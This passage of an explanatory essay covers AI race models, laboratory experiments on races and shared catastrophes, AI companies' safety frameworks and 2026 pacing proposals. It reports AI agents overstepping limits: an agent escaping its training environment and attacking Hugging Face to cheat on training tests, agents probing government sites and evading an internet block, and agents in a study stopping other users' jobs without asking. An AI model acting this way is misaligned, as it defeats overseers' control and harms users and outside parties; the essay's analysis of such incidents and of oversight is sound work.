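Shared ruin restrains Fudenberg and Koh's firms but not the player in *Strategic Preemption*, mainly because the two models make different assumptions about the rival. *Strategic Preemption* explicitly treats the rival's acceleration as a given, not as something to deter, so its player compares deploying now with letting the rival deploy now. This comparison leaves out the option of neither deploying, which would be worth 0 to each player in the example. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, one firm's restraint can lead the other to hold back, and then the danger disappears.

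*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) presents a simpler model that contains both situations. Two countries each choose between careful and accelerated development. Suppose the country that reaches AGI first gains 100 and the other gains 20, but each loses 50 if either accelerates. A country that accelerates alone has a three in four chance of finishing first. The expected payoffs are as follows.

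| | Rival is careful | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| It is careful | 60 | −10 |
| It accelerates | 30 | 10 |

If the rival accelerates, accelerating is better by 20, and would be even if the shared cost were 500. If the rival is careful, the shared cost arises only if the country accelerates, and here it is large enough to make being careful better. The model is an assurance game when the shared cost is above 20 and a prisoner's dilemma when it is below 20. The suicide region corresponds only to the right-hand column.

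Choosing between the two models requires knowing how a rival responds when a competitor visibly slows down. The models differ in how much a player risks by slowing down to find out. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, the leader loses about 1.5 per cent of the value of its future profits if it slows down and its rival does not follow. In the suicide region, a player that waits when its rival does not loses its only chance at the prize and is still exposed to the ruin.

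How much a company or country loses by waiting depends on whether the first success decides the contest permanently. The threat of future racing has some force if whoever comes second can still earn, catch up and retaliate, but none if the first success gives lasting control over everyone else. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader gains safety by pacing even while its rival races, because a rival that is still below the threshold endangers no one. That would be false if a less capable rival could cause the same disaster by being careless.

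The effect of monitoring may change during a race. *Strategic Preemption* allows that the leader can take its time over safety if reliable monitoring shows that a rival is far from being able to deploy. Near the end, the same monitoring could prompt a player that is behind to deploy an unsafe system for fear of losing for good. If both sides foresee this, restraint may break down much earlier. Abraham and colleagues point out that players who know exactly when a repeated prisoner's dilemma will end have reason to defect from the first round. In their own repeated model, AGI may arrive in any round, and restraint is easier to sustain when AGI is unlikely to arrive in the next round and careful development brings large benefits in the meantime.

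Rivals would also need to know where the danger begins and how great it is. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model know both, but real firms may disagree. A firm that honestly believed it was still below the threshold could keep racing, and a competitor with a more pessimistic estimate would think the agreement had been broken and start racing too.

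## Experiments on races and shared catastrophes

The players in race models always make the best move available to them. Real people may misjudge the odds, copy a rival or refuse to be reckless, so researchers have had volunteers play similar games for small sums of money.

### A race worth two pounds

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired people online and asked each to act for a company in a technology race. In every round, both players chose safe or unsafe development at the same time. A safe choice moved a player forward 1 step and an unsafe choice 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth onwards each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split them. In each round, players also earned 1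 point each if both chose safe development and 2 points each if both chose unsafe development. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 points and the safe player 0.6.

At the end, a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The chance of this grew with the share of unsafe moves they had made, up to 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the version of the game. Only the winner faced this risk, whereas in Armstrong and colleagues' model a disaster hits every team.

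The table shows the average points for players who make the same move in every round.

| Maximum risk | Both always safe | Both always unsafe | One always unsafe, one always safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 each | 61 each | 109 and 5 |
| 60% | 59 each | 27 each | 49 and 5 |
| 90% | 59 each | 7 each | 12 and 5 |

When the maximum risk is 60 or 90 per cent, both players do much better if neither makes an unsafe move. But a player needs only one more unsafe move than the rival to take the whole prize. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 per cent, a player who makes one unsafe move against a rival who makes none can expect about 99 points instead of 59.

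Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered their main predictions, recording them before collecting data. They expected people to play safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60. They also expected people's taste for risk, measured beforehand with a choice between six gambles, to predict how often they played unsafe. Neither prediction held. After the first round, 56 per cent of moves were unsafe at each level of risk.

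When the maximum risk was 10 per cent, the figure was 64 per cent. The difference was barely statistically significant, and the researchers added the 10 per cent version later, with new participants. About 69 per cent of them were South African, compared with 23 per cent in the 60 per cent version, so the groups differed in nationality as well as in the risk they faced.

The researchers then looked for other patterns in the 2,888 decisions that 338 participants made after the first round. People were more likely to play unsafe if their rival had just done so. The coefficient was 0.607, which multiplies the odds by about 1.8 and would raise an even chance of an unsafe move to 65 per cent. Players were also less likely to play unsafe the further ahead they were, and more likely the further behind. The coefficient was −0.296 for each step ahead, so a one-step lead would lower an even chance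 to 43 per cent.

These analyses were exploratory: the researchers chose them after seeing that their predictions had failed. Testing the same data in enough ways will produce some pattern that passes a significance test by luck, so an exploratory result is a good reason to run another experiment but does not confirm anything by itself. The finding about rivals is the more robust of the two because it appeared in every version of this regression that included the rival's last move. However, in the preregistered type of analysis, which allows some pairs to be more reckless than others throughout, the coefficient fell to 0.282 and narrowly missed significance.

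The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The effect was significant only when the regression controlled for each player's first move, and even then it applied only to rounds after both players had been safe. If a player had just made an unsafe move, being ahead was associated with slightly more unsafe play.

Neither result establishes causation, because a rival's unsafe move may have been a response to something the player did earlier. Pairing people with computer rivals that switch to unsafe moves at random would separate the rival's effect on the player from the player's effect on the rival. The study also can't show how much of the risk-taking came from competition, because everyone in it had a rival.

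### The same race played by language models

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play this race against copies of themselves. In the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano played unsafe 17 per cent of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22 per cent, Claude Opus 5 33 per cent and GPT-5.4-nano 54 per cent. People did so 56 per cent of the time, and the three Gemini models between 73 and 83 per cent.

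The models also varied much less from one race to the next. When the researchers grouped similar sequences of moves, they found eleven common patterns. People produced all eleven, while all of Claude Opus 5's races fell into two. GPT-5.4-nano had almost the same average as people, but about half of its races matched none of the patterns.

Claude Opus 5 was unsafe in nearly every round when the maximum risk was 10 per cent and almost never when it was 90 per cent. This is close to the best strategy given the payoffs, and human players did not switch so sharply. GPT-5-nano hardly reacted to the risk. A line in the instructions describing the company's executive as fond of risk had a much larger effect. Moving from the most cautious description to the boldest raised unsafe play by 51 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Human players' own taste for risk had almost no connection with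 how they played.

It is unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues fully tested the understanding of only one model, the small Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 per cent of the time. They also ran races with three, four and five players, using the two GPT models. Unsafe play did not rise steadily with the number of players, although the simplest race model predicts that it would. The payoffs also changed with the number of players, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of adding players.

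### Reaching a target together

In other games, the players share a danger instead of racing each other, and they can avoid it only by paying enough between them. Manfred Milinski and colleagues introduced the best-known version in 2008. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, a later study that repeated part of the experiment, describes the rules. Six people received €40 each. In each of ten rounds, they could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, everyone kept what they had left, and the fund paid for a newspaper advertisement about climate change. If it fell short, they had a 10, 50 or 90 per cent chance of losing what they had left.

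A fair share of the target is €20, which leaves each player €20. If nobody pays anything, each player can expect to keep an average of €36 when the risk is 10 per cent, €20 when it is 50 per cent and €4 when it is 90 per cent. A group that fails at 10 per cent has therefore made a financially reasonable choice. At 90 per cent, the game resembles the herders' assurance game. If the other five players pay €20 each, the sixth should too, but if nobody else pays, one player's €40 cannot reach the target. Even at 90 per cent, only about half the groups succeeded.

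Talking helps in such a game. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, ran a similar game in Australia with a known target of $120, in which groups that fell short lost 90 per cent of their remaining money. Before the first and sixth rounds, each player proposed a total for the group and made a non-binding pledge of their own. Nine of ten groups reached the target. Similar pledges greatly increased the chance of success in an earlier experiment by Tavoni and colleagues, which also had a known target. Unlike the herders in the prisoner's dilemma, a player in these games who believes the others' pledges has a good reason to pay as well.

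### Why an uncertain threshold is worse than an uncertain loss

The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg reported in 2012 that groups cooperated just as well when they did not know how bad the catastrophe would be, but that cooperation collapsed when they did not know where the threshold lay. Their 2014 follow-up, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, varied how much the players knew about the threshold.

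Each of ten players had €20, plus €11 to spend on chips. Each could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1, and every chip bought paid €0.05 to each of the ten players. If the group bought fewer chips than the threshold, every player lost €15. The players exchanged proposals and pledges, then bought their chips simultaneously in a single round.

If the threshold is 150 and the group is about to buy exactly 150 chips, a player who holds back one expensive chip saves €1 and misses a return of €0.05, but loses €15 to the catastrophe, so nobody would do this on purpose. If the threshold is instead equally likely to lie anywhere between 100 and 200, the missing chip raises the chance of catastrophe by only one percentage point. That costs the player €0.15 on average, less than the €0.95 gained by holding the chip back, and every other player has the same incentive. Because the ten players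 together lose about €2 for each €1 that one of them saves, the assurance game has become a prisoner's dilemma.

Uncertainty about the loss does not have this effect, because a known threshold still makes each player's contribution decisive. If the threshold is 150 and the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, falling one chip short still guarantees the catastrophe, at an average cost of €15.

With these prices, the temptation to hold back a chip disappears when the range is less than about 16 chips wide. Barrett and Dannenberg tested ranges wider and narrower than this, with ten groups for each.

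| Threshold | Average cost to a player of holding back a chip that saves €0.95 | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15.00 | 80% |
| 145 to 155 | about €1.50 | 40% |
| 140 to 160 | about €0.75 | 0% |
| 135 to 165 | about €0.50 | 0% |
| 100 to 200 | about €0.15 | 0% |

Only ten groups played with each range, but the pattern fits the theory closely. The 40 per cent figure may understate how well the groups with the narrowest range did. According to Hurlstone and colleagues, those groups' purchases gave them a 75 per cent chance of avoiding the loss, averaged over all possible thresholds.

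If AI firms know only that danger begins somewhere in a wide range of capability, they are in the same position as the players in the bottom row. Each small advance adds little to the risk, and the firm that makes it keeps the whole profit. Learning where the danger begins would restrain them more than learning that the catastrophe would be worse than they thought.

Hurlstone and colleagues tested whether better information partway through could help a group avoid the catastrophe. They told thirty groups of six that the threshold might be anywhere from $0 to $240, which was all the money a group had. Before the sixth of ten rounds, they unexpectedly told ten groups that it was between $84 and $156, and another ten that it was between $108 and $132. The remaining ten groups learned nothing new.

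The groups that learned nothing about the threshold had a 42 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe, compared with 90 per cent for groups that knew it from the start. The uninformed groups still seem to have done nearly as well as they could have together, although Hurlstone and colleagues describe the result as uncertainty undermining cooperation. By their own calculations, with so wide a range of possible thresholds, the best plan for the group as a whole was to pay about $107 and accept a 44 per cent chance of safety, because complete safety would have cost everything. The groups paid $101 on average, whereas pure self-interest would have produced about $11.

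Cooperation failed more clearly in the groups that received the wider warning. They would have done best by paying $156, which guaranteed safety, but they paid about $109, which gave them a 38 per cent chance of avoiding the catastrophe. The narrower warning raised the chance to 61 per cent, though with so few groups the improvement over 42 per cent could be luck. Only two of those ten groups paid the $132 needed to guarantee safety. That would have cost each member $22, just $2 more than an equal share of $120, the middle of the range.

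### AI agents with a shared budget

People increasingly hand tasks to AI agents, which interact with other people's agents. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared teams in which each user had their own agent with a single agent that served everyone. In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight AI usage budget that was too small for all their jobs. A single Claude Opus 5 agent completed work worth 64 per cent of the best possible total. Separate Opus 5 agents managed 30 per cent when they could message each other and 7 per cent when they couldn't.

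Many agents did nothing at all, which was a bigger problem than overuse, even though the setup resembles a commons. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66 per cent in teams of four to 10 per cent in teams of sixteen. Larger teams also used more of the budget on jobs they never finished. Agents running on GPT and Qwen models often stopped or shrank other users' jobs without asking, between 4 and 7 times per run. Runs in which this happened usually scored higher than others, presumably because at least one agent was setting priorities.

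In another setting, agents arranged group meals and bookings, and one user had a special request, such as eating early because of medication. The request was nearly always sent to the agent that placed the order, but in a third to a half of cases that agent ordered before the message arrived. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed cases and blocked orders until the agent had read its messages, Opus 5 teams honoured the request 73 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent when rerun without the block. At a simulated clinic, clearer instructions about urgent patients raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 71 to 95 per cent, compared with 84 per cent for a single agent without those instructions.

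None of these repairs changed what any user stood to gain. The agents failed mostly because they missed messages, gave up too early or left the decision to others. Rules about who does what can fix those problems, but they would not restrain a firm that profits from ignoring them.

Agents can fail because they are too alike. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents saw the same record of a shared resource. Groups running on a model called Sol completed an average of 6 of 8 possible jobs. The average rose to 7.25 when each agent also received a different number, and fell to 5.1 when all nine received the same number. The different numbers spread choices more evenly within each group, without making agents more likely overall to choose either option.

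### From small stakes to firms and states

Players in the race experiment could win a prize of at most £2, and nobody in these studies could lose their own money. The 56 per cent rate of unsafe moves depends on the prize, the risk and the length of the race, all of which the researchers chose, so it is a poor guide to how often AI companies cut corners.

Comparisons between versions of a game are more useful, especially where the theory does not depend on the size of the stakes. If every sum in Barrett and Dannenberg's game were a billion times larger, the dividing line would still be about 16 chips. The experiment shows that people who are free to talk and have good reason to avoid a loss still fail where the theory predicts they will. Governments might calculate more carefully than students, but in the prisoner's dilemma that would make them more likely to hold back.

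The players also had information that rivals outside the laboratory lack. In the race, each could see all the other's moves and how much risk they had built up, but AI companies can hide their progress and states can hide weapons. In the threshold games, the experimenter announced the range and everybody believed it, whereas governments may dispute whether there is a threshold at all. These differences probably make cooperation look easier than it is.

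Other differences, however, make coordination easier outside the experiments. Companies and states deal with each other for years and can sign contracts, pass laws and send inspectors, unlike strangers who play a game for twenty minutes.

Participants in a laboratory experiment also can't go out of business. Hurlstone and colleagues' players paid about nine times what was in their self-interest and went home with a little less money. An equally generous company might lose its investors or its best engineers to a competitor, and then its generosity would no longer affect the result.

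## AI companies under competition, 2023 to 2026

Unlike the players in an experiment, AI companies can write rules for themselves in advance, and since 2023 the largest have done so. But a company that keeps a burdensome safeguard when its rivals don't may fall behind, and the companies soon began to account for this risk in their rules.

### Promises with a way out

In September 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a Responsible Scaling Policy, promising to pause training or delay release whenever its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, followed in December with a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind in May 2024 with a Frontier Safety Framework. Under all three, the company names dangerous abilities, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, tests its models for them, and promises stronger safeguards once a model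 passes a threshold. The companies did most of the testing themselves, and each could rewrite its own rules.

All three later made their promises depend on what rivals did. In October 2024 Anthropic added that if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", because its own contribution to the danger would then be small. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards stricter than the rival's.

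OpenAI's last condition limits how far standards can fall. If two companies both follow it, neither can be the first to drop below the other. But a third company that has made no such promise could lead both to lower their standards to just above its own.

The argument that one more careless company adds little danger is also stronger for misuse than for accidents. If criminals can already design a weapon with a rival's model, they lose little when another company's model refuses to help. But each company's models can get out of control separately. If two companies each run a 5 per cent risk of a disastrous accident, the total risk is nearly 10 per cent, so the second company's carelessness almost doubles the risk.

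In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and adds regular public reports on risk. According to TIME, Anthropic still promised to delay development if its leaders believed both that it was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. This condition resembles Armstrong and colleagues' model with public information, in which the leading team takes only as many precautions as its lead allows.

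### An escape and a letter

In July 2026 the public learned of an accident at OpenAI. Dupré (2026) reports in *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs* that an AI agent escaped, without the company's knowledge, from the closed environment where OpenAI was training it. Together with other agents, it attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, to try to cheat on its training tests.

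The same month, employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking for the "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter did not commit their employers to anything. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) reports that nearly 1,400 people had signed it by mid-September.

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its new Astra models, and had put later training plans on hold. It cited the attack and preliminary evidence that Astra might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework, which requires OpenAI to slow down at that level. The written promise seems to have had some effect, but OpenAI alone decided how long to pause, and it was rewriting the framework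 at the time. It had released GPT-6 Astra by 11 September. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that use was so heavy that OpenAI temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan.

### Amodei's three steps

That weekend Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down. He argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that this was necessary because AI had begun to speed up its own development, known as recursive self-improvement, and because the Hugging Face attack showed what badly behaved agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers.

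He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. They check that it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Banking has a precedent in supervisors who work inside banks.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
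3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. The other two steps partly depend on it, since Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests that firms find it harder to hold back together when they cannot see each other's unreleased work.

Martin's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed with Amodei within a day. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already told staff that he might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with rivals. But Leicht had heard little from the rest of the industry about the substance of Amodei's plan. Ten days after the essay, *Everyone in AI wants to be stopped, so why is nobody stopping* (2026) noted that these companies were all still building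 what they said they feared. The White House science adviser had told them that they were free to stop if they thought their products were dangerous. Each company could indeed stop on its own, but they were asking for a way to stop together.

### The Accord and the November proposals

On 29 September President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control, none of which limits how fast a company may develop AI. Companies should monitor what their models can do and how they behave, including whether they break into other systems. An internal team should check these controls, an independent outsider should also assess them, and a board committee should make sure the company fixes any problems.

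The Accord created no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", as Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei called the Accord only "a start". Amodei later said it advocated steps similar to his proposal for embedded evaluators. But outsiders can assess a company's controls without having an employee's access, so a company could satisfy the Accord while showing them much less than embedded evaluators would see.

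On 30 November Amodei (2026) set out five principles for a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which Parekh (2026) summarises in *AI: Pacing 2.0*. Companies would have to assess a model's risks when they began training it or using it internally. A government agency, or testers it licensed, would examine the most advanced models and could block a training run. Evaluators would work inside the companies. A waiting period would prevent new models from immediately helping to build their successors. Finally, an agency would hold back models that reached certain capabilities without matching safeguards. In September Amodei had also suggested limiting the computing power that companies spend on making models more capable. He now prefers capability thresholds, because they reward a company for making its models safer.

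According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), Anthropic immediately adopted a 14-day waiting period before using a new advanced model to help build later ones, although Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days.

At present, a 14-day wait would slow development very little. METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. Even if the company lost all that help during the wait, it would do in 14 days what would otherwise take about seven, so the wait would set it back about a week for each new model. In practice the delay would be shorter, because older models could still help. The wait would matter more if development became much faster. If an AI could build its successor overnight, a 14-day wait would limit development to about 26 generations a year, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would limit it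 to between four and six.

A few hours later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Parekh points out that they did not specify a role for government, a waiting period or a means of enforcement.

The table compares what each step of 2026 involved.

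| Step | Promise | What binds | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter, July | None, only a request for tools | Nothing | Nobody |
| OpenAI's pause, August | Two weeks without reinforcement learning on Astra | OpenAI's own framework | OpenAI |
| Amodei's first essay, September | Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | Anthropic's word | The evaluators |
| Rivals' support, September | None, only agreement that AI should slow down | Nothing | Nobody |
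| White House Accord, September | Four layers of control and audit | The signatories' word | Internal teams, outside auditors and board committees |
| Anthropic's wait, November | 14 days before a new model helps build others | Anthropic's word | The evaluators, if they have the access Amodei described |
| Amodei's proposed law, November | Duties for all leading companies | The law, if Congress passes it | A government agency, licensed testers and embedded evaluators |

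Only the last of these could force a company to keep its promise. American legislation on AI has largely stalled (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Democratic leaders want a bill, and their party takes control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, but a bill would normally still need Trump's signature.

### Why companies that want to slow down keep going

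Martin compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other will not take advantage. But if each would slow down once it had that assurance, they are in an assurance game. The chief executives' public statements do not show which game they are in, because even a company that meant to cheat would gain from persuading its rivals to slow down. The sacrifices a company makes are better evidence of whether it would slow down too.

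Much of the progress is also hidden in unreleased models. Evaluators inside Anthropic can reassure OpenAI about Anthropic, but Anthropic learns nothing about OpenAI unless OpenAI lets evaluators in too. Singer adds that the science of verification is still young and that it is not yet clear what is technically possible.

Even with full access, evaluators would need to know what to look for. The companies could define a slower pace by what their models can do, by how much computing power they use, or by how they divide it between serving customers and developing new systems. A company that kept its computing power constant but found a much more efficient way to train would be pacing itself by the second definition but not by the first. In November, Leicht (2026) still thought that no one knew what pacing meant in practice (*Putting Pacing Into Practice*).

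Competition law makes it harder for AI companies to agree to slow down. Since 1890 the United States has prohibited agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. If several companies agree to release better products more slowly, their customers may be worse off and the companies may save money, as in a cartel, so a court may find it hard to tell whether they did it for safety. A company can legally slow down by itself, but Amodei concedes that some useful kinds of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. Congress could exempt an agreement from competition law, or impose the same limit on every company so that they wouldn't need an agreement. Without such a law, the government can use competition law against companies that agree to slow down, and Leicht notes that some people say Trump could do so.

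Investors push in the same direction. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public at valuations above $1 trillion, and AI stocks fell in the week after the chief executives called for a slowdown. According to Basu, Anthropic's leaked prospectus described a path to a valuation of over $2 trillion while warning investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Altman postponed OpenAI's public offering until the company could "make confident safety decisions", though it was reportedly still seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

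Shareholders may put less pressure on AI companies than the companies fear. Anthropic went public in November, and its shares rose about 8 per cent on the morning it announced its waiting period and a delay to its next model. Share prices move for many reasons, so one morning's trading proves little, but investors evidently did not panic over a delay of a few weeks. They might react differently to a delay of a year.

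Finally, an agreement among a few companies leaves out the rest. Leicht thinks that if even one major developer refuses to join, the world faces almost as much risk as before. His claim is a little stronger than some race models suggest, because in those models one company's restraint leads others to slow down too. Chinese developers did not sign the Accord, and China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's call as "fearmongering".

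### Competing to be safer

Amodei argues that competition can also improve safety, which he calls a "race to the top". Anthropic publishes safety techniques that others can use, and its responsible practices attract talented staff. When people accept a job at Anthropic because of some practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. He writes that after a few people have done this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect.

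This would change companies' incentives without any agreement between rivals. Suppose a safeguard slows a company down, a loss of 3 units, but attracts engineers and customers worth 4. The company will adopt it whatever the others do. If the loss is 10, the same gain in reputation will not make up for it. The mechanism should therefore work best for measures that barely slow a company down, such as publishing test results, and worst for long delays.

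The history of the safety frameworks fits this fairly well. OpenAI published one three months after Anthropic, and Google DeepMind followed five months later. But the companies could have copied one another or responded separately to the same public worries in 2023. Clauses that let them relax their safeguards also appeared at one company after another within six months, so if the companies were copying one another, they copied these clauses too.

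Evidence about recruits comes mainly from Amodei, who has an obvious interest in the conclusion and gives no figures. Embedded evaluators are a better test, because outsiders can see whether other companies give evaluators the same access. Less than three weeks after Anthropic's commitment, six companies agreed in the Accord to independent assessment, although the Hugging Face attack had given them a separate reason to do so. The waiting period is a harder case because it slows companies down. Anthropic itself chose a period less than a quarter as long as the shortest one Amodei recommends.

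Amodei also acknowledges that a company has more influence over the others when it is ahead, but that staying ahead speeds up the whole field. If Anthropic makes its rivals twice as careful but also makes them hurry, the net effect could be good or bad. He believes that Anthropic's record justifies the strategy, and says that the company has at times given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Judging whether the strategy was justified would require knowing how fast and how careful the other companies would have been without Anthropic, which nobody can observe.

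### Whom a slowdown would protect

Some critics think the leading companies want rules because rules would protect them. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry shapes regulation to its own advantage. If audits and evaluators cost every developer $50 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on them, while a newcomer with $100 million would spend 50%. A limit on progress could also preserve the existing ranking, in which Anthropic is near the top. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that Sacks had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, also reports an unfavorable reception outside Anthropic.

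The critics can quote Amodei's first essay, in which he wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". But several of his proposals would be odd choices for a company seeking protection. Under them, the government could stop Anthropic's training runs, states could pass stricter laws than the federal one, and a company that complied would still be liable for harm. Small developers whose models are far from the most advanced would be largely exempt from the rules, although a challenger would face the full rules just as it caught up.

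The proposal could be right even if it benefits its author. Whether it mainly protects incumbents depends on details Congress would have to settle, such as who pays for the evaluators and whether an agency can refuse a newcomer for reasons other than safety.

Another objection is that slowing down postpones the benefits of AI. Amodei expects AI to help cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and his father died of a disease for which a cure arrived a few years later. On his own view, delay would lead to deaths that earlier cures could prevent. Suppose a year's delay led to 10 million such deaths. Counting only the 8 billion or so people alive today, the delay would still save more lives than were lost if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than about an eighth of a percentage point. Someone who thinks the danger is remote, or that companies would waste the extra year,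 can reasonably reject the delay, but anyone who puts the risk at several per cent and thinks safety research could remove a tenth of it should accept it.

The value of a pause therefore depends largely on how companies would use the time. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers. He now believes another year or two of work on current models could greatly reduce the risk. Leicht warns that halting progress and resuming it later from a worse position would be a blunder, and prefers to adjust the speed as conditions change.

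### Who has slowed down

OpenAI paused training a second time in September. According to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, it had just disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites during the summer. It promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked*, it resumed on 1 October after 11 days, though KQED's dates suggest a pause of about six days. Experimental models had found a way around a block on internet access.

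These pauses delayed OpenAI somewhat, but both followed accidents, and a company whose agents have just attacked outsiders has good reasons to stop and repair its systems even if it has no concern about the race. OpenAI also continued other work, and on 29 September, with training still paused, it presented a range of products meant to make AI more persistent and independent. EconoTimes' *Altman Says AI Training Requires an Extremely Strong Case for Human Control* reports that in November Altman told the UN Security Council that developers should put off training a model unless they can make an "extremely strong" case that people will stay in control. He left developers to judge whether their own case was strong enough.

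Anthropic's conduct is somewhat better evidence of restraint. The company postponed pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. The company moved staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. It also delayed full internal use of one advanced model.

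A six-week delay matters in this industry, but it is small compared with how much AI has sped up research. Suppose that AI doubles the pace of a company's research, and the company stops all of it for six weeks in a year. In the remaining 46 weeks, it still does what would once have taken 92. Anthropic did not stop all its research, so it probably lost less than the company in this example. In January it will have to decide whether its safeguards are good enough to begin training, and it has promised to wait longer if they are not.

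## Nuclear and biological weapons: a control plan refused and a ban broken

Disarming alone is more dangerous for a state than slowing down alone is for an AI company, because the state could lose its territory rather than customers, and it has no court or police force to call on. Governments therefore arm as a precaution, and their neighbours arm too because they can't be sure that precaution is the only motive.

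### Arming out of fear

Political scientists call this problem the security dilemma. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) defined it as a situation in which many of the steps a state takes to be safer make other states less safe. Two governments that want only to be left alone can therefore end up in an arms race or even a war. The risk depends on whether attacking is easier than defending and whether weapons for attack look different from weapons for defence.

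Suppose two neighbours have 100 battalions each. If an attacker needs three times the defender's numbers to win, both are safe, and either could double its army without threatening the other. But if new weapons let an attacker win with 80 per cent of the defender's numbers, neither is safe. To be safe against 100 battalions, one needs more than 125. The other then needs more than 156, and so on, because no pair of armies leaves both safe. In a crisis, each also has a reason to strike first.

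A fortress can only be used for defense, while a tank can also be used to invade. When states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones, a peaceful state can buy defensive weapons without alarming anyone, and a state that buys offensive weapons reveals its intentions.

| | Offensive and defensive arms look different | They look alike |
|---|---|---|
| Defending is easier | Very safe | Arming causes alarm, but both sides can be secure |
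| Attacking is easier | Attack may pay, but peaceful states get a warning | Very dangerous |

Nuclear weapons are hard to place in this table. There is no reliable defence against them, which seems to favour the attacker. But if a state's nuclear force can survive a surprise attack, for instance because its missiles are on submarines, it can destroy the attacker afterwards, so attacking makes no sense. In 1946 no state had such a force. The United States had a few bombs and the Soviet Union had none.

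The security dilemma explains races between states that would be content with safety. If one state wants to expand, the other is right to be afraid, and reassurance won't end the race. Gavin recalls in *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis* that Jervis himself later argued that the security dilemma did not cause the Cold War.

### The American plan and the Soviet reply

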